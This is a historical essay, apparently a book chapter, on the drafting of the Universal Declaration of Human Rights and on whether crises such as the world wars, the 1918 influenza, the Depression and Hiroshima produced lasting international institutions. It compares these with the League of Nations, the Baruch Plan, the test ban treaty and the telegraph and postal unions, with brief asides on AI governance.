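Two paragraphs of the preamble, 88 of the Declaration's nearly 1,800 words, concern the past. De Baets (2026), in *The View of the Past in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, follows both through the drafts. One of them is about atrocities:

- In June 1947, Cassin first wrote of massacres in "two world wars". He then changed this to massacres and barbarities before and especially during the last war.
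- In June 1948, the Commission kept the reference to the Second World War but replaced "ignorance" of human rights with "disregard", because "ignorance" sounded like an excuse for the Axis powers.
- On 15 November 1948, France proposed naming Nazism and racialism. The Soviet Union and the Philippines agreed, but Ecuador, Australia, Cuba, Chile, Brazil and Belgium wanted to name neither a period nor a culprit.
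- On 30 November, France and Australia offered a compromise, which says only that "disregard and contempt for human rights have resulted in barbarous acts".

Delegates who wanted to remove references to the war argued that other regimes had committed similar crimes and that any list would be incomplete. Many also wanted a text that would not look dated in a few decades. De Baets finds no evidence that they were trying to hide the Holocaust.

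The Assembly voted on each part separately, and this paragraph received 56 votes, with none against. Only 48 delegations then voted for the whole Declaration, so the eight that abstained had apparently all accepted what it says about the past. Governments that disagreed about rights could still agree on the memory of the war. The sentence also has an older source. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 blamed public calamities on "ignorance, neglect, or contempt" of the same rights, and Cassin used this formula to describe what had just happened.

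The other historical paragraph says that people may be driven to rebel against tyranny as a last resort if the law does not protect their rights. Humphrey had given the right to resist oppression its own article. The Commission moved it to the preamble in May 1948, and Cuba tried to restore the article that autumn. Cuba's delegate cited Latin America's wars of independence, Cassin cited 1789 and recent events, and the Soviet delegate cited the French and Russian revolutions. Britain's delegate said that resistance had been a duty after the Nazi invasions, but he opposed a general right because nobody could say when tyranny began. Eleanor Roosevelt feared that people would use such a right to incite sedition. Delegates drew opposite conclusions from the war, and the preamble kept the reference to rebellion without calling it a right.

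### Three rights through the drafts

The philosopher Johannes Morsink makes the fullest case that the war shaped the articles as well as the preamble. His *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999) traces the document to a shared revulsion at the Holocaust and collects moments when delegates defended an article by recalling what the Nazis had done. The articles on torture, nationality and asylum are good tests of his argument, because the Nazis' victims had needed protection on all three. The American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which the states of the Americas adopted in Bogotá in the spring of 1948, offers a comparison from a region that saw little of the fighting.

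| Right | Humphrey, June 1947 | Commission, June 1948 | Final text, December 1948 | American Declaration, 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from torture | No torture, unusual punishment or indignity | No torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment | Same as June 1948 | Humane treatment in custody; no cruel, infamous or unusual punishment |
| Nationality | A right to a nationality; no loss of it as a punishment | No arbitrary loss of nationality; a right to change it | A right to a nationality, with the protections of June 1948 | A right to the nationality that the law gives, and to change it |
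| Asylum | States may grant asylum to political refugees | A right to seek and be granted asylum | A right to seek and "to enjoy" asylum | A right to seek and receive asylum, in accordance with each country's laws |

Bans on cruel and unusual punishment go back to the English Bill of Rights of 1689. The Declaration's article on torture also covers treatment that is not a punishment, such as a medical experiment. In October 1948 Bodil Begtrup of Denmark told the Assembly's committee that she had read about Nazi experiments on prisoners in a report by the UN War Crimes Commission. The Commission on Human Rights had agreed on the wording four months earlier, so her remark can explain why delegates supported the article, but not where it came from.

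The right to a nationality is more closely linked to Nazi policy. In November 1941 the German government took citizenship away from German Jews living abroad, including those it deported. Cassin wanted to give the UN and its members a duty to prevent statelessness, and a draft of December 1947 put stateless people under UN protection. The final article omits both provisions and gives everyone a right to a nationality without saying which country must grant it.

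Governments weakened the article on asylum where it would have restricted them most. Before the war, many countries had turned away Jewish refugees, and the Commission's draft would have given refugees a right to "be granted" asylum. Britain proposed replacing those words with "to enjoy", and under the adopted wording a refugee has a right to asylum only once a state has chosen to offer it. The war led governments to take up the problem, but they still did not accept a duty to admit refugees.

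### Articles with older sources

Other articles owe little to the war. Article 8, on the right to a remedy in national courts, came from a Mexican proposal modelled on the American Declaration and on *amparo*, a Latin American procedure that lets people ask a court to protect their constitutional rights. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) shows that the right to share in the benefits of science goes back to a draft by the Inter-American Juridical Committee. It adds that Nazi crimes and the atomic bomb had made the drafters well aware of what science could do without moral limits. Morsink's later commentary, *Article by Article*, describes the first sentence of Article 1 as almost a rewrite of the French declaration of 1789.

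Humphrey's staff collected some 50 national constitutions. Many of the Latin American ones already contained rights to work, education and social security, and Mexico's had protected workers since 1917. Humphrey wrote in his memoirs that he borrowed freely from a list of rights that Panama had sponsored in San Francisco. The American Law Institute, a body of American lawyers, had written the list.

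About a quarter of the Declaration concerns fair trials and other legal protections. Scoop's *Right to Recognition Before the Law* notes that the drafters saw these articles as the strongest defence against another regime like the Nazis', but that developed countries already had all of them in their laws. The German "Night and Fog" order of December 1941, under which the occupiers made people disappear without trial, gave delegates a reason to restate the existing principle that everyone is a person before the law.

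Even if older constitutions and declarations supplied most of the Declaration's content, the war may explain why governments agreed to put it into one international text. Morsink accepts that the Cold War, the women who lobbied the drafters and Latin American socialism influenced the Declaration. But he ranks the Holocaust above them, in a passage that De Baets (2021) quotes in *The Debate about the Role of the Holocaust*.

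### Did the drafters have the Holocaust in mind?

The historian Samuel Moyn denied this in *The Last Utopia* (2010). He found that delegates often mentioned Nazi barbarity in the Assembly's debates on the Declaration, but never the murder of the Jews as such. Nathan Kurz compared Jewish organisations' submissions to the UN with the official summaries, and argued in 2021 that UN officials had deliberately cut references to the genocide.

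De Baets searched the published records for words indicating awareness of it. The records of the Genocide Convention, which the Assembly adopted one day before the Declaration, provide a comparison.

| Term | Declaration (3,157 pages) | Genocide Convention (2,217 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Jew, Jewish (except in names) | 11 | 23 |
| Concentration camp | 13, of which 2 refer to Soviet camps | 7 |
| Gas chamber | 0 | 5 |
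| Extermination | 2 | 155 |

De Baets concludes that the drafters had a "moderate" awareness of the Holocaust. He rejects Kurz's charge of deliberate silence because the summaries also shortened submissions from other organisations and speakers could correct the summaries. Word counts are a crude measure, since delegates met to agree on wording and had little reason to describe crimes they had all heard of. But 11 mentions in more than 3,000 pages are hard to reconcile with Morsink's view that nothing mattered more than the Holocaust.

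De Baets also thinks the sceptics cannot explain the success of the idea of human dignity after 1945. But by his own account, the idea had begun to revive in the late 1930s, before the genocide.

Moyn and Morsink disagree more about the Holocaust than about the war in general. Both accept that delegates had Nazi crimes in mind, which is enough to link the Declaration to a catastrophe. The timing is a more serious problem for Morsink's theory that anyone with a normal moral sense would react to such atrocities by affirming human rights. The Allies publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews in December 1942, yet in 1944 the great powers left human rights almost entirely out of their plan for the UN. Photographs of the camps in 1945 may have made the facts harder to ignore. Even so, moral shock was not enough without the smaller states, which had wanted human rights in the Charter and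 had enough votes in San Francisco to insist.

### A response to the war or a text for the 1970s

*A World Made New* (2001), by the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, also treats the Declaration as a response to the war but gives more credit to the people who wrote it. In her account, they finished just before the Cold War would have made agreement impossible. The Soviet Union had been blockading West Berlin since June 1948, and that December the Assembly refused a Soviet request to put off the vote for a year.

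Moyn argues more broadly that the Declaration hardly mattered at the time. In his account, few people outside the UN took up human rights in the 1940s, and human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s, after socialism and anti-colonial nationalism had disappointed many of their supporters. Morsink (2019) replied in *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Holocaust* that today's human rights movement descends directly from revulsion at the Holocaust.

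Quiroga-Villamarín doubts that 1948 was a "Grotian moment", lawyers' term for a period when new rules of customary international law form unusually fast. (Customary rules bind states because states follow them and believe that they must.) In his reading, most delegates expected a strong state to provide work, welfare and religious freedom, partly in return for people's wartime sacrifices. Delegates from countries as different as Haiti, Belgium, Cuba and Saudi Arabia warned against too much individualism. In the 1970s, activists and scholars began to read the Declaration as a list of individual claims against the state, and to assume that it had always been one. President Biden repeated this later reading in 2021, when he told the General Assembly that the UN's founders had put the rights of individuals at the centre.

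Moyn probably underestimates the Declaration's influence in the generation after 1948. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 names it in the preamble, and several constitutions of newly independent African states did the same around 1960. But his dates still limit how much the war can explain, because much of the Declaration's influence depended on political changes a generation after the war helped to produce it.

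### Why governments could accept it

Many of the governments that voted for the Declaration were violating it. Southern US states enforced racial segregation, and Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands ruled colonies whose people had few political rights. Article 2 of the Declaration gives the same rights to people in territories that do not govern themselves.

Officials knew about the contradiction. During the 1945 talks on how to try the Nazi leaders, the American negotiator Robert Jackson said that a government's treatment of its own citizens did not ordinarily justify outside interference. As Schabas explains, the Allies therefore let the Nuremberg tribunal punish crimes against humanity only if they were connected with the war or another crime under its jurisdiction. Jackson acknowledged that the United States sometimes treated its minorities unfairly.

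At its first session in 1947, the Commission on Human Rights decided that it had no power to act on complaints, and its parent body confirmed this in August. People were already writing to the UN to say that governments had violated their rights, and UN staff acknowledged and filed the letters. In October the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, an American civil rights organisation on whose board Eleanor Roosevelt sat, petitioned the UN about racial discrimination. The Soviet Union wanted the UN to investigate, American officials opposed it, and the petition led to nothing. The Soviet delegates attacked segregation and colonial rule throughout the drafting, but were no more willing than the Americans to let outsiders investigate their own country. The Commission could not act on complaints until 1967.

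Two of the period's leading international lawyers judged the Declaration harshly. Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in 1950 that such a declaration has moral authority only in proportion to the sovereignty that states give up for it, and they had given up none. Hans Kelsen argued that nobody has a right in the legal sense without some way to enforce it.

The Declaration's lack of legal force also made agreement easier. In a war of attrition, states settle sooner when they have less to gain by winning. A non-binding text reduces that gain, because a government that dislikes an article loses little by letting it pass. It also lets governments agree for different reasons. In his introduction to a UNESCO survey of philosophers, Jacques Maritain recalled delegates with opposing ideologies saying that they agreed on the rights as long as "no one asks us why". Governments have so far mostly taken the same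 route with AI. Chesterman describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

American power explains less about the Declaration than it does about the IMF. Ikenberry argues that a war's dominant victor accepts limits on its own power in return for other states' consent to the new order. The Declaration did not bind the United States, so the United States had little to offer in such an exchange. Small and middle-sized states did much of the work on the Declaration, and it gave the United States no special rights.

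### Binding treaties after the same war

Governments negotiated binding agreements on human rights in the same years, so it is possible to compare how long each kind took.

| Agreement | Drafting began | Adopted or signed | In force | Complaints by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 1947 | December 1948 | Not applicable | None |
| Genocide Convention | 1947 | December 1948 | January 1951 | None |
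| European Convention on Human Rights | 1949 | November 1950 | September 1953 | Only against states that agreed; against all members since 1998 |
| The two International Covenants | 1947 | December 1966 | January and March 1976 | Only against states that agree |

The Genocide Convention shows that a worldwide treaty could pass quickly. It is also the agreement with the clearest link to the Holocaust. In April 1948 the American chairman of its drafting committee said that the massacre of the Jews had prompted the Assembly to start work on it. But it covers one crime that few governments expected to commit, and its drafters narrowed it by leaving out the killing of political groups. It also set up no international court to try offenders.

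The European Convention demanded more of governments than the Declaration did. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik examined which governments had wanted a court with compulsory powers and a right for individuals to complain. Support came mainly from new or restored democracies such as France, Italy and Ireland. Britain and the Scandinavian countries resisted, together with less democratic governments such as those of Greece and Turkey. If the strongest or most secure democracies had been spreading their values, Britain and the Scandinavian countries should have led the effort.

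Moravcsik argues that a government gives up some freedom of action if it fears what its successors may do. A secure democracy gains little from an outside court and may lose cases there. A government that has recently seen a democracy collapse may want a court that a later dictator, or a communist majority, would find hard to ignore. This resembles the argument about uncertainty over one's future position, but here the uncertainty is about who will govern at home.

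On Moravcsik's account, the war mattered because it had left several European countries with fragile new democracies, not because its horrors had changed what all governments wanted. Britain had fought the same war and wanted the weaker version. Moravcsik's sample is small, and the historian Marco Duranti offers another motive in *The Conservative Human Rights Revolution* (2017). He argues that British and French conservatives backed the Convention partly to restrain socialist governments. Both explanations involve politicians binding their rivals at home. The compromise made the court and individual complaints optional. In 1951 Britain became the first country to ratify the Convention, but it did not accept individual complaints until 1966.

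The worldwide treaty that the Commission had planned since 1947 took much longer. Communist and many developing countries wanted it to include social and economic rights, but Western governments thought courts could not enforce such rights. In 1952 the Assembly split the treaty into two Covenants. Colonial powers wanted to be able to exclude their colonies, as the European Convention allowed, but the Assembly refused. Britain, which had accepted equal rights for colonial subjects in a declaration, contested the same principle when it was part of a treaty.

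The Covenants are a counterexample to the idea that binding agreements need a crisis. They owed much to decolonisation, which more than doubled the UN's membership between 1948 and 1966. The new states formed a majority interested in self-determination and racial equality. De Baets shows that in 1952 the drafters had removed the paragraphs about barbarism and rebellion. After the Covenants were adopted in 1966, each needed 35 ratifications, which took nearly ten more years. The United States ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights only in 1992 and has never ratified the one on economic and social rights.

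### What the Declaration changed

States have continued to use the Declaration. More than 90 have put its language and principles into their constitutions, according to the UN Human Rights Office. The Soviet Union, which had abstained in the 1948 vote, promised in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to act in line with the Declaration. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then demanded that their governments keep that promise and honor the Covenants. Since 2008, the UN has reviewed every member's record against the Declaration, whatever treaties the country has ratified.

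Courts have differed on the Declaration's legal force. In 1980 the International Court of Justice cited it when condemning Iran for holding American diplomats hostage. The same year, an American appeals court used it as evidence that customary international law forbids torture, and allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a Paraguayan police officer in New York. But the US Supreme Court said in 2004 that the Declaration does not by itself impose legal obligations. De Baets reports that most experts now consider it part of customary law, a stronger claim than the Supreme Court accepted.

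Political support for the Declaration is weaker than its fame suggests. It was available in 576 languages by January 2025, more than any other document, but that November the United States did not attend its scheduled UN human rights review. In 2000, police in Belarus arrested the activist Vladimir Velichkin for handing out copies of the Declaration.

It is hard to measure whether the Declaration has changed what governments do. Economists can compare members of the GATT with non-members, but the Declaration applied to every country at once, so there is no comparison group. Studies of the later human rights treaties disagree. Oona Hathaway found in 2002 that countries that had ratified them often behaved no better than others, and sometimes worse. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found improvements mainly in countries between dictatorship and stable democracy, where people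 had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them.

The Declaration's weak obligations probably helped it survive. A government can ignore it without giving up a membership or defying a court judgment, so none has had much reason to repudiate it. Its general wording also let a later generation with different aims adopt it. The GATT also lasted with provisional terms and easy exit, but its members exchanged tariff cuts that they could withdraw from one another, and the Declaration contains no such exchange. It gained force as governments copied it into constitutions and treaties, and as their own people demanded that they keep to it.

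## Crises without lasting institutions, and institutions without crises

The four post-war institutions all followed a crisis and lasted, so they cover only one of the four combinations of crisis and outcome needed to test the claim. The First World War, the influenza of 1918, the Depression and the bombing of Hiroshima were crises as severe as any, but each led to an institution that failed or to none for years. The telegraph and postal unions were founded in the nineteenth century without a catastrophe to prompt them, and both still exist.

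### The League of Nations

Chesterman credits the First World War with the creation of the League of Nations, and the war did lead to it quickly. A commission at the Paris peace conference, working mainly from British and American drafts, wrote a full draft of the League's Covenant in less than two weeks in February 1919. The League opened in January 1920. By the late 1930s governments were ignoring it on questions of war and peace, and they dissolved it in April 1946.

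Many accounts attribute the League of Nations' failure to the absence of the United States. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the peace treaty that contained the League's Covenant, seven votes short of two-thirds. Republicans had attached conditions, and President Wilson had asked his supporters to vote against that version. A majority of senators was therefore willing to join on some terms.

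The members' promises to one another were a deeper problem. Article 16 of the Covenant required them to cut off trade at once with any member that went to war in breach of its rules, but in 1921 they agreed that each government would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. Sanctions hurt the countries that imposed them, while every member benefited if they deterred aggressors, so each government had a reason to leave sanctions to others. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, a League commission took about a year to report. The Assembly endorsed the findings in February 1933, Japan announced that it would leave the League, and no member imposed sanctions.

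Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 is a better test, because this time the League acted. Within seven weeks about fifty members had imposed sanctions, which Italy could not veto. But the sanctions did not cover oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany, and they feared that American companies would supply whatever they withheld. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the members lifted the sanctions in July.

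American membership might have closed the gap in the oil supply, but it would not have removed the main weakness, which was that the strongest members had more to gain from a separate arrangement with an aggressor than from punishing it. Parts of the system that required less of governments did better. The same peace treaty created the International Labour Organization, which still exists and whose conventions bind only the states that ratify them.

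### The influenza of 1918

Estimates of deaths from the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 run from about 17 million to 100 million, and even the lowest exceeds the number of soldiers who died in the First World War. Yet governments created no strong health body in response. An office in Paris, which governments had agreed on in 1907, already collected reports on cholera, plague and yellow fever. When governments revised the main sanitary treaty in 1926, they added epidemics of typhus and smallpox to the diseases a country had to report, but not influenza. The League of Nations set up its own health organisation, whose first large task was typhus in eastern Europe. The United States, which belonged to the Paris office but not to the League, refused to let the League take the office over. The World Health Organization opened only in 1948.

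Wartime censorship and the peace negotiations kept influenza off the diplomatic agenda, and the worst was over within about a year. Even if the negotiators had discussed it, they would have had little to agree on. Many doctors blamed a bacterium, and researchers did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933. Doctors at the time had no test for the disease and no effective vaccine. Quarantine could protect a remote country, as it did Australia until early 1919, but Australia did not need a treaty to impose it.

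In 1952, when no pandemic was under way, the World Health Organization set up a network of laboratories to track strains of influenza. By then virologists could identify the strains, and each country's laboratories learned more by exchanging samples than by working alone. The lasting institution for influenza therefore came a generation after the 1918 pandemic, when governments had something useful to do together.

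### The London conference of 1933

During the Depression, governments met at the World Economic Conference in London from 12 June to 27 July 1933, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1933, General, Volume I*. *‘The Fetishes of So-Called International Bankers’* (2008) describes how sixty-five countries came to discuss the "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies that were severely restricting trade.

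France and other European countries wanted to stabilise currencies on a gold standard first, while the American government preferred to talk about tariffs. France had already turned down an American offer and demanded a permanent agreement, according to *London Economic Conference of 1933*. Central bankers, meeting separately at the Bank of England, thought they were close to a temporary one when President Roosevelt's message of 3 July arrived. In it, he argued that a sound economy at home mattered more to a nation's well-being than the price of its currency (Roosevelt, 1933, *Wireless to the London Conference*). He sent a second, politer message a few days later, but Time reported that he had not changed his position at all.

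Roosevelt had taken the dollar off gold in April, and its falling value helped American exporters. According to EBSCO's *London Economic Conference*, he feared that a stable dollar would hurt them. *World Economic Conference* adds that he did not want to limit his options in case the slump got worse.

A simple model shows why a slump can make such agreements harder to keep. Suppose two countries each gain 2 a year if both hold their currencies steady and 1 if both devalue. If only one devalues, it gains 3 and the other gains nothing.

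1. In any single year, each country does better by devaluing, whatever the other does.
2. Over many years, an agreement can still hold. A country that breaks it gains an extra 1 in the first year, then loses 1 in every later year because the other retaliates.
3. If a country values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, the later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. They outweigh the extra 1 if δ is at least 1/2.
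4. Now suppose that a slump raises the gain from devaluing alone from 3 to 5. Breaking the agreement brings an extra 3 in the first year, and the agreement holds only if δ is at least 3/4.

A slump may also lower δ, because a government with a quarter of its workforce unemployed gives less weight to benefits that are five years away.

The model probably makes Roosevelt look too selfish. In *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1985), Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found that countries which left gold earlier tended to recover faster. They argued that if many countries had devalued together, most of them could have benefited, because each could have expanded its money supply. On that view, a return to fixed rates in 1933 would have spread the wrong policy. The two sides disagreed about what the problem was as well as about who should bear the burden of fixing it. France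 remembered the inflation of the 1920s, while the United States had just been through almost four years of falling prices. The Tripartite Agreement came in 1936, when France finally devalued and the two governments were no longer on opposite sides of the question.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the shock of the atomic bombings in August 1945, together with the recent war, led officials to take up proposals they would normally have thought naive. The most detailed was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which a group of consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department. They assumed that inspecting national nuclear plants would not be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant itself.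 If a government ran such a plant, that alone would prove a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what the plant was for.

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch presented a revised version to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), its main terms were these:

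- The authority would own or manage all dangerous activities, license and inspect the rest, and have free access to every country.
- No great power could use its veto in the Security Council to protect a state that broke the agreement.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Most of the argument was about the veto, and Time reported that even delegates who had applauded Baruch called his veto clause "unrealistic" in private. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

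The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources and offered nothing equivalent in return. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that the plan asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention ended the plan's chances of adoption. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

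Better diplomacy might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. One of his scientific advisers had complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

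Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that the Soviet Union thought vital to its survival. Many American officials expected their monopoly, which ended in August 1949, to last for years and saw no urgent need to trade it away. Agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two powers having equal conventional and nuclear strength.

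Baruch explained why slow detection was dangerous. Once the technology had spread, he said, a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. In the model of the two currencies, a violation that goes unnoticed for k years benefits the violator for all k years, and the agreement holds only if δᵏ is at least 1/2. A country with a δ of 0.8 would keep an agreement if it expected its cheating to be noticed within three years, but not if it expected to hide it for four. With atomic bombs, even one year of undetected cheating might have decided a war.

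### From the IAEA to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, nine months after Stalin's death, to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Soviet government was sceptical but joined the negotiations because it wanted scientific contacts and political influence, and did not want to leave the field to the United States. The IAEA began work in 1957. It owned no mines, had no authority over nuclear weapons, and could inspect only material and plants that states had placed under its safeguards. Hiroshima had led to the Baruch Plan, and the IAEA was what governments could agree on after giving that plan up, so it is hard to see the agency as the institution that Hiroshima made possible. Belfield (2024) proposes a similar agency for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and notes that the wider nuclear regime took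 decades to build.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two governments were close to war. Within a year they had reached two agreements.

The first was the hotline. According to the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) and the official history printed with it, the United States had proposed fast communication between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union in July. Each had included the idea in a large disarmament plan that the other would not accept. After the crisis the Americans offered it separately, and the two governments signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963. They agreed to set up a telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, keep a radio link through Tangier in reserve, and split the cable's rent. Neither gave up any weapons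 or admitted any inspectors.

The second was a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes eight years of talks in which the United States insisted on inspections and the Soviet Union treated them as spying. In September 1961 President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which needed no inspections. The Soviet Union refused anything less than a complete ban. Two months after the Cuban crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept two or three inspections, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew that offer and proposed a limited ban. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days, on terms close to those he had rejected in 1961.

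#### How much the Cuban crisis explains

Fear of fallout is the main rival explanation for the treaty. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was almost twice as powerful as expected and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts. The Nuclear Museum quotes two scholars who call the treaty a direct response to such concerns. Fear of fallout explains why governments wanted to stop atmospheric tests in particular. But eight years of public concern had not prevented a record 178 tests in 1962, so fear of fallout does not explain the treaty's date, which the Cuban crisis fits better.

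Neither explains why the ban left out underground tests. The Soviet Union held that instruments outside its borders were enough to check compliance, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. They were enough for explosions in the open air, but the United States did not think they were enough for underground ones. In the months after the crisis, the same governments agreed to ban the tests they could check from a distance and failed to agree on the rest. They completed a treaty against all tests only in 1996, and it has never entered into force.

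#### What changed between 1946 and 1963

By 1963 each side could destroy many of the other's cities. The United States still had several times as many warheads, but it no longer had a monopoly to defend, and the Soviet Union no longer had to fear that an agreement would leave it without a bomb. Stalin was dead, and both governments had learned a good deal about detecting nuclear explosions.

The negotiators in 1963 were also trying to do much less. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy. Under the 1963 treaty, both countries kept their arsenals and went on testing underground, and Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. The smaller demand was probably the most important change. A complete test ban was far milder than the Baruch Plan,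 yet it failed in 1963 because the two sides could not agree on whether to allow a handful of inspections by foreigners. A plan for international ownership of every dangerous nuclear plant would hardly have done better, even after the Cuban missile crisis.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also left the largest arsenals in place. States that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for help with civil nuclear energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in preventing other states from getting the bomb. China's first test in October 1964 gave them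 a new reason to do so. Most of the world has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan, which never did, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, thought they had a great deal to gain from a bomb of their own.

### The telegraph and postal unions

Washington and Moscow could use existing technical standards for their hotline. The memorandum refers to the recommendations of two committees of the International Telecommunication Union, which began in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union.

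Before 1865, telegrams often stopped at frontiers, where a clerk wrote out the message and handed it to a colleague on the other side, who sent it on over a different system at a different price. From 1850, groups of neighbouring states formed regional unions to deal with this. In 1865 twenty governments merged these arrangements into one convention, with common rules for handling messages and a common unit for settling accounts. Three years later they set up a permanent office in Bern. Prussia and Austria both signed the convention, and they remained members after fighting each other in 1866.

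Post offices faced a similar problem, because each pair of countries needed its own treaty on rates. The 22 states that signed the postal treaty at Bern in October 1874 would have needed 231 separate treaties (22 × 21 / 2). The new union treated its members as a single postal territory. Each country kept the postage it collected and delivered foreign letters without charging the sender's country, on the assumption that most letters receive a reply. Heinrich von Stephan, a German postal official, had drawn up the plan in 1868, but the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 delayed the conference that founded the union.

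Routine gains were enough because nobody profited by breaking the rules. A telegraph office that uses a code its neighbours cannot read gains nothing, because its messages do not arrive, whereas a country that devalues alone in the currency model gains 3 instead of 2. Governments still had to divide the benefits. France, which earned money by carrying other countries' mail, stayed out of the postal union until 1876. When mail flows became unequal, the rules came under strain. In 1969 members introduced payments for delivering one another's mail. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave because it was delivering cheap packets from China at a loss. The other members let it set its own rates in 2019, and it stayed.

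If a "major" institution is one for which governments give up something they value, the institutions governing stamps and telegrams may be too minor to refute the claim that major institutions require a crisis. The human rights Covenants of 1966 and the WTO count against even that narrower claim.

### Which conditions separate success from failure

The table rates each case on five conditions that might explain the outcome. The ratings are judgements, and several are open to argument.

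| Case | Outcome | Concentration of power | Plan ready beforehand | Shared diagnosis | Ability to verify | Gains from acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph and postal unions, 1865 and 1874 | Lasted | Low | Yes | Yes | Easy | Low |
| League of Nations, 1919 | Founded, then failed | Low without the United States | Several drafts | Partial | Easy | High |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | No strong body | Low | No | No | Hard | Some, through quarantine |
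| London conference, 1933 | No agreement | Low | Rival plans | No | Easy | High |
| IMF and World Bank, 1944 | Lasted | High | Yes | Mostly | Fairly easy | Moderate |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No agreement | High: one state had the bomb | Yes | Partial | Hard | High |
| GATT, 1947 | Lasted | High | Yes | Mostly | Easy | Moderate |
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | Lasted | High, but small states mattered | Yes | On the rights, not the reasons | Not attempted | Low, as nothing was binding |
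| IAEA, 1957 | Lasted | Two rivals | Yes | On civil uses only | Limited | Low |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | Lasted | Two rivals | Yes | Yes | Easy | Low |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Lasted | Two rivals | Yes | Between the superpowers | Partial | Low for most, high for a few |

Concentration of power does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Bretton Woods succeeded when power was highly concentrated, and the 1865 telegraph agreement succeeded when it was not, while the American nuclear monopoly made agreement harder in 1946. Every success had a plan ready, but so did two failures, the League of Nations and the Baruch negotiations, so a plan seems necessary but far from sufficient. A shared diagnosis of the problem distinguishes them somewhat better, since it was missing in 1918 and 1933.

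How much states could gain by acting alone matches the outcomes best. These gains were high in three of the four failures. Among the successes, they were high only for the few states that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or left it. Verification helps only if someone is willing to act on what it reveals. Everyone could see that Italy had invaded Ethiopia, but punishing Italy also hurt the countries that did it. Under the GATT, by contrast, a member that lost from a violation could withdraw its own tariff cuts, which its protected industries welcomed.

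Eleven cases are too few to establish much of this. Five conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never appear. The cases are also not independent, because three come from one post-war settlement and four involve the same two rivals. Anyone who fills in the table also knows how each case ended, so if states kept an agreement, it is easy to decide that they had little to gain from breaking it.

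The two halves of the test ban offer a cleaner comparison, because the governments, the year and the crisis were the same but verification differed. The comparison is still imperfect, because underground tests were also the ones the American military most wanted to keep.

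## Later crises compared, from the ozone hole to COVID-19

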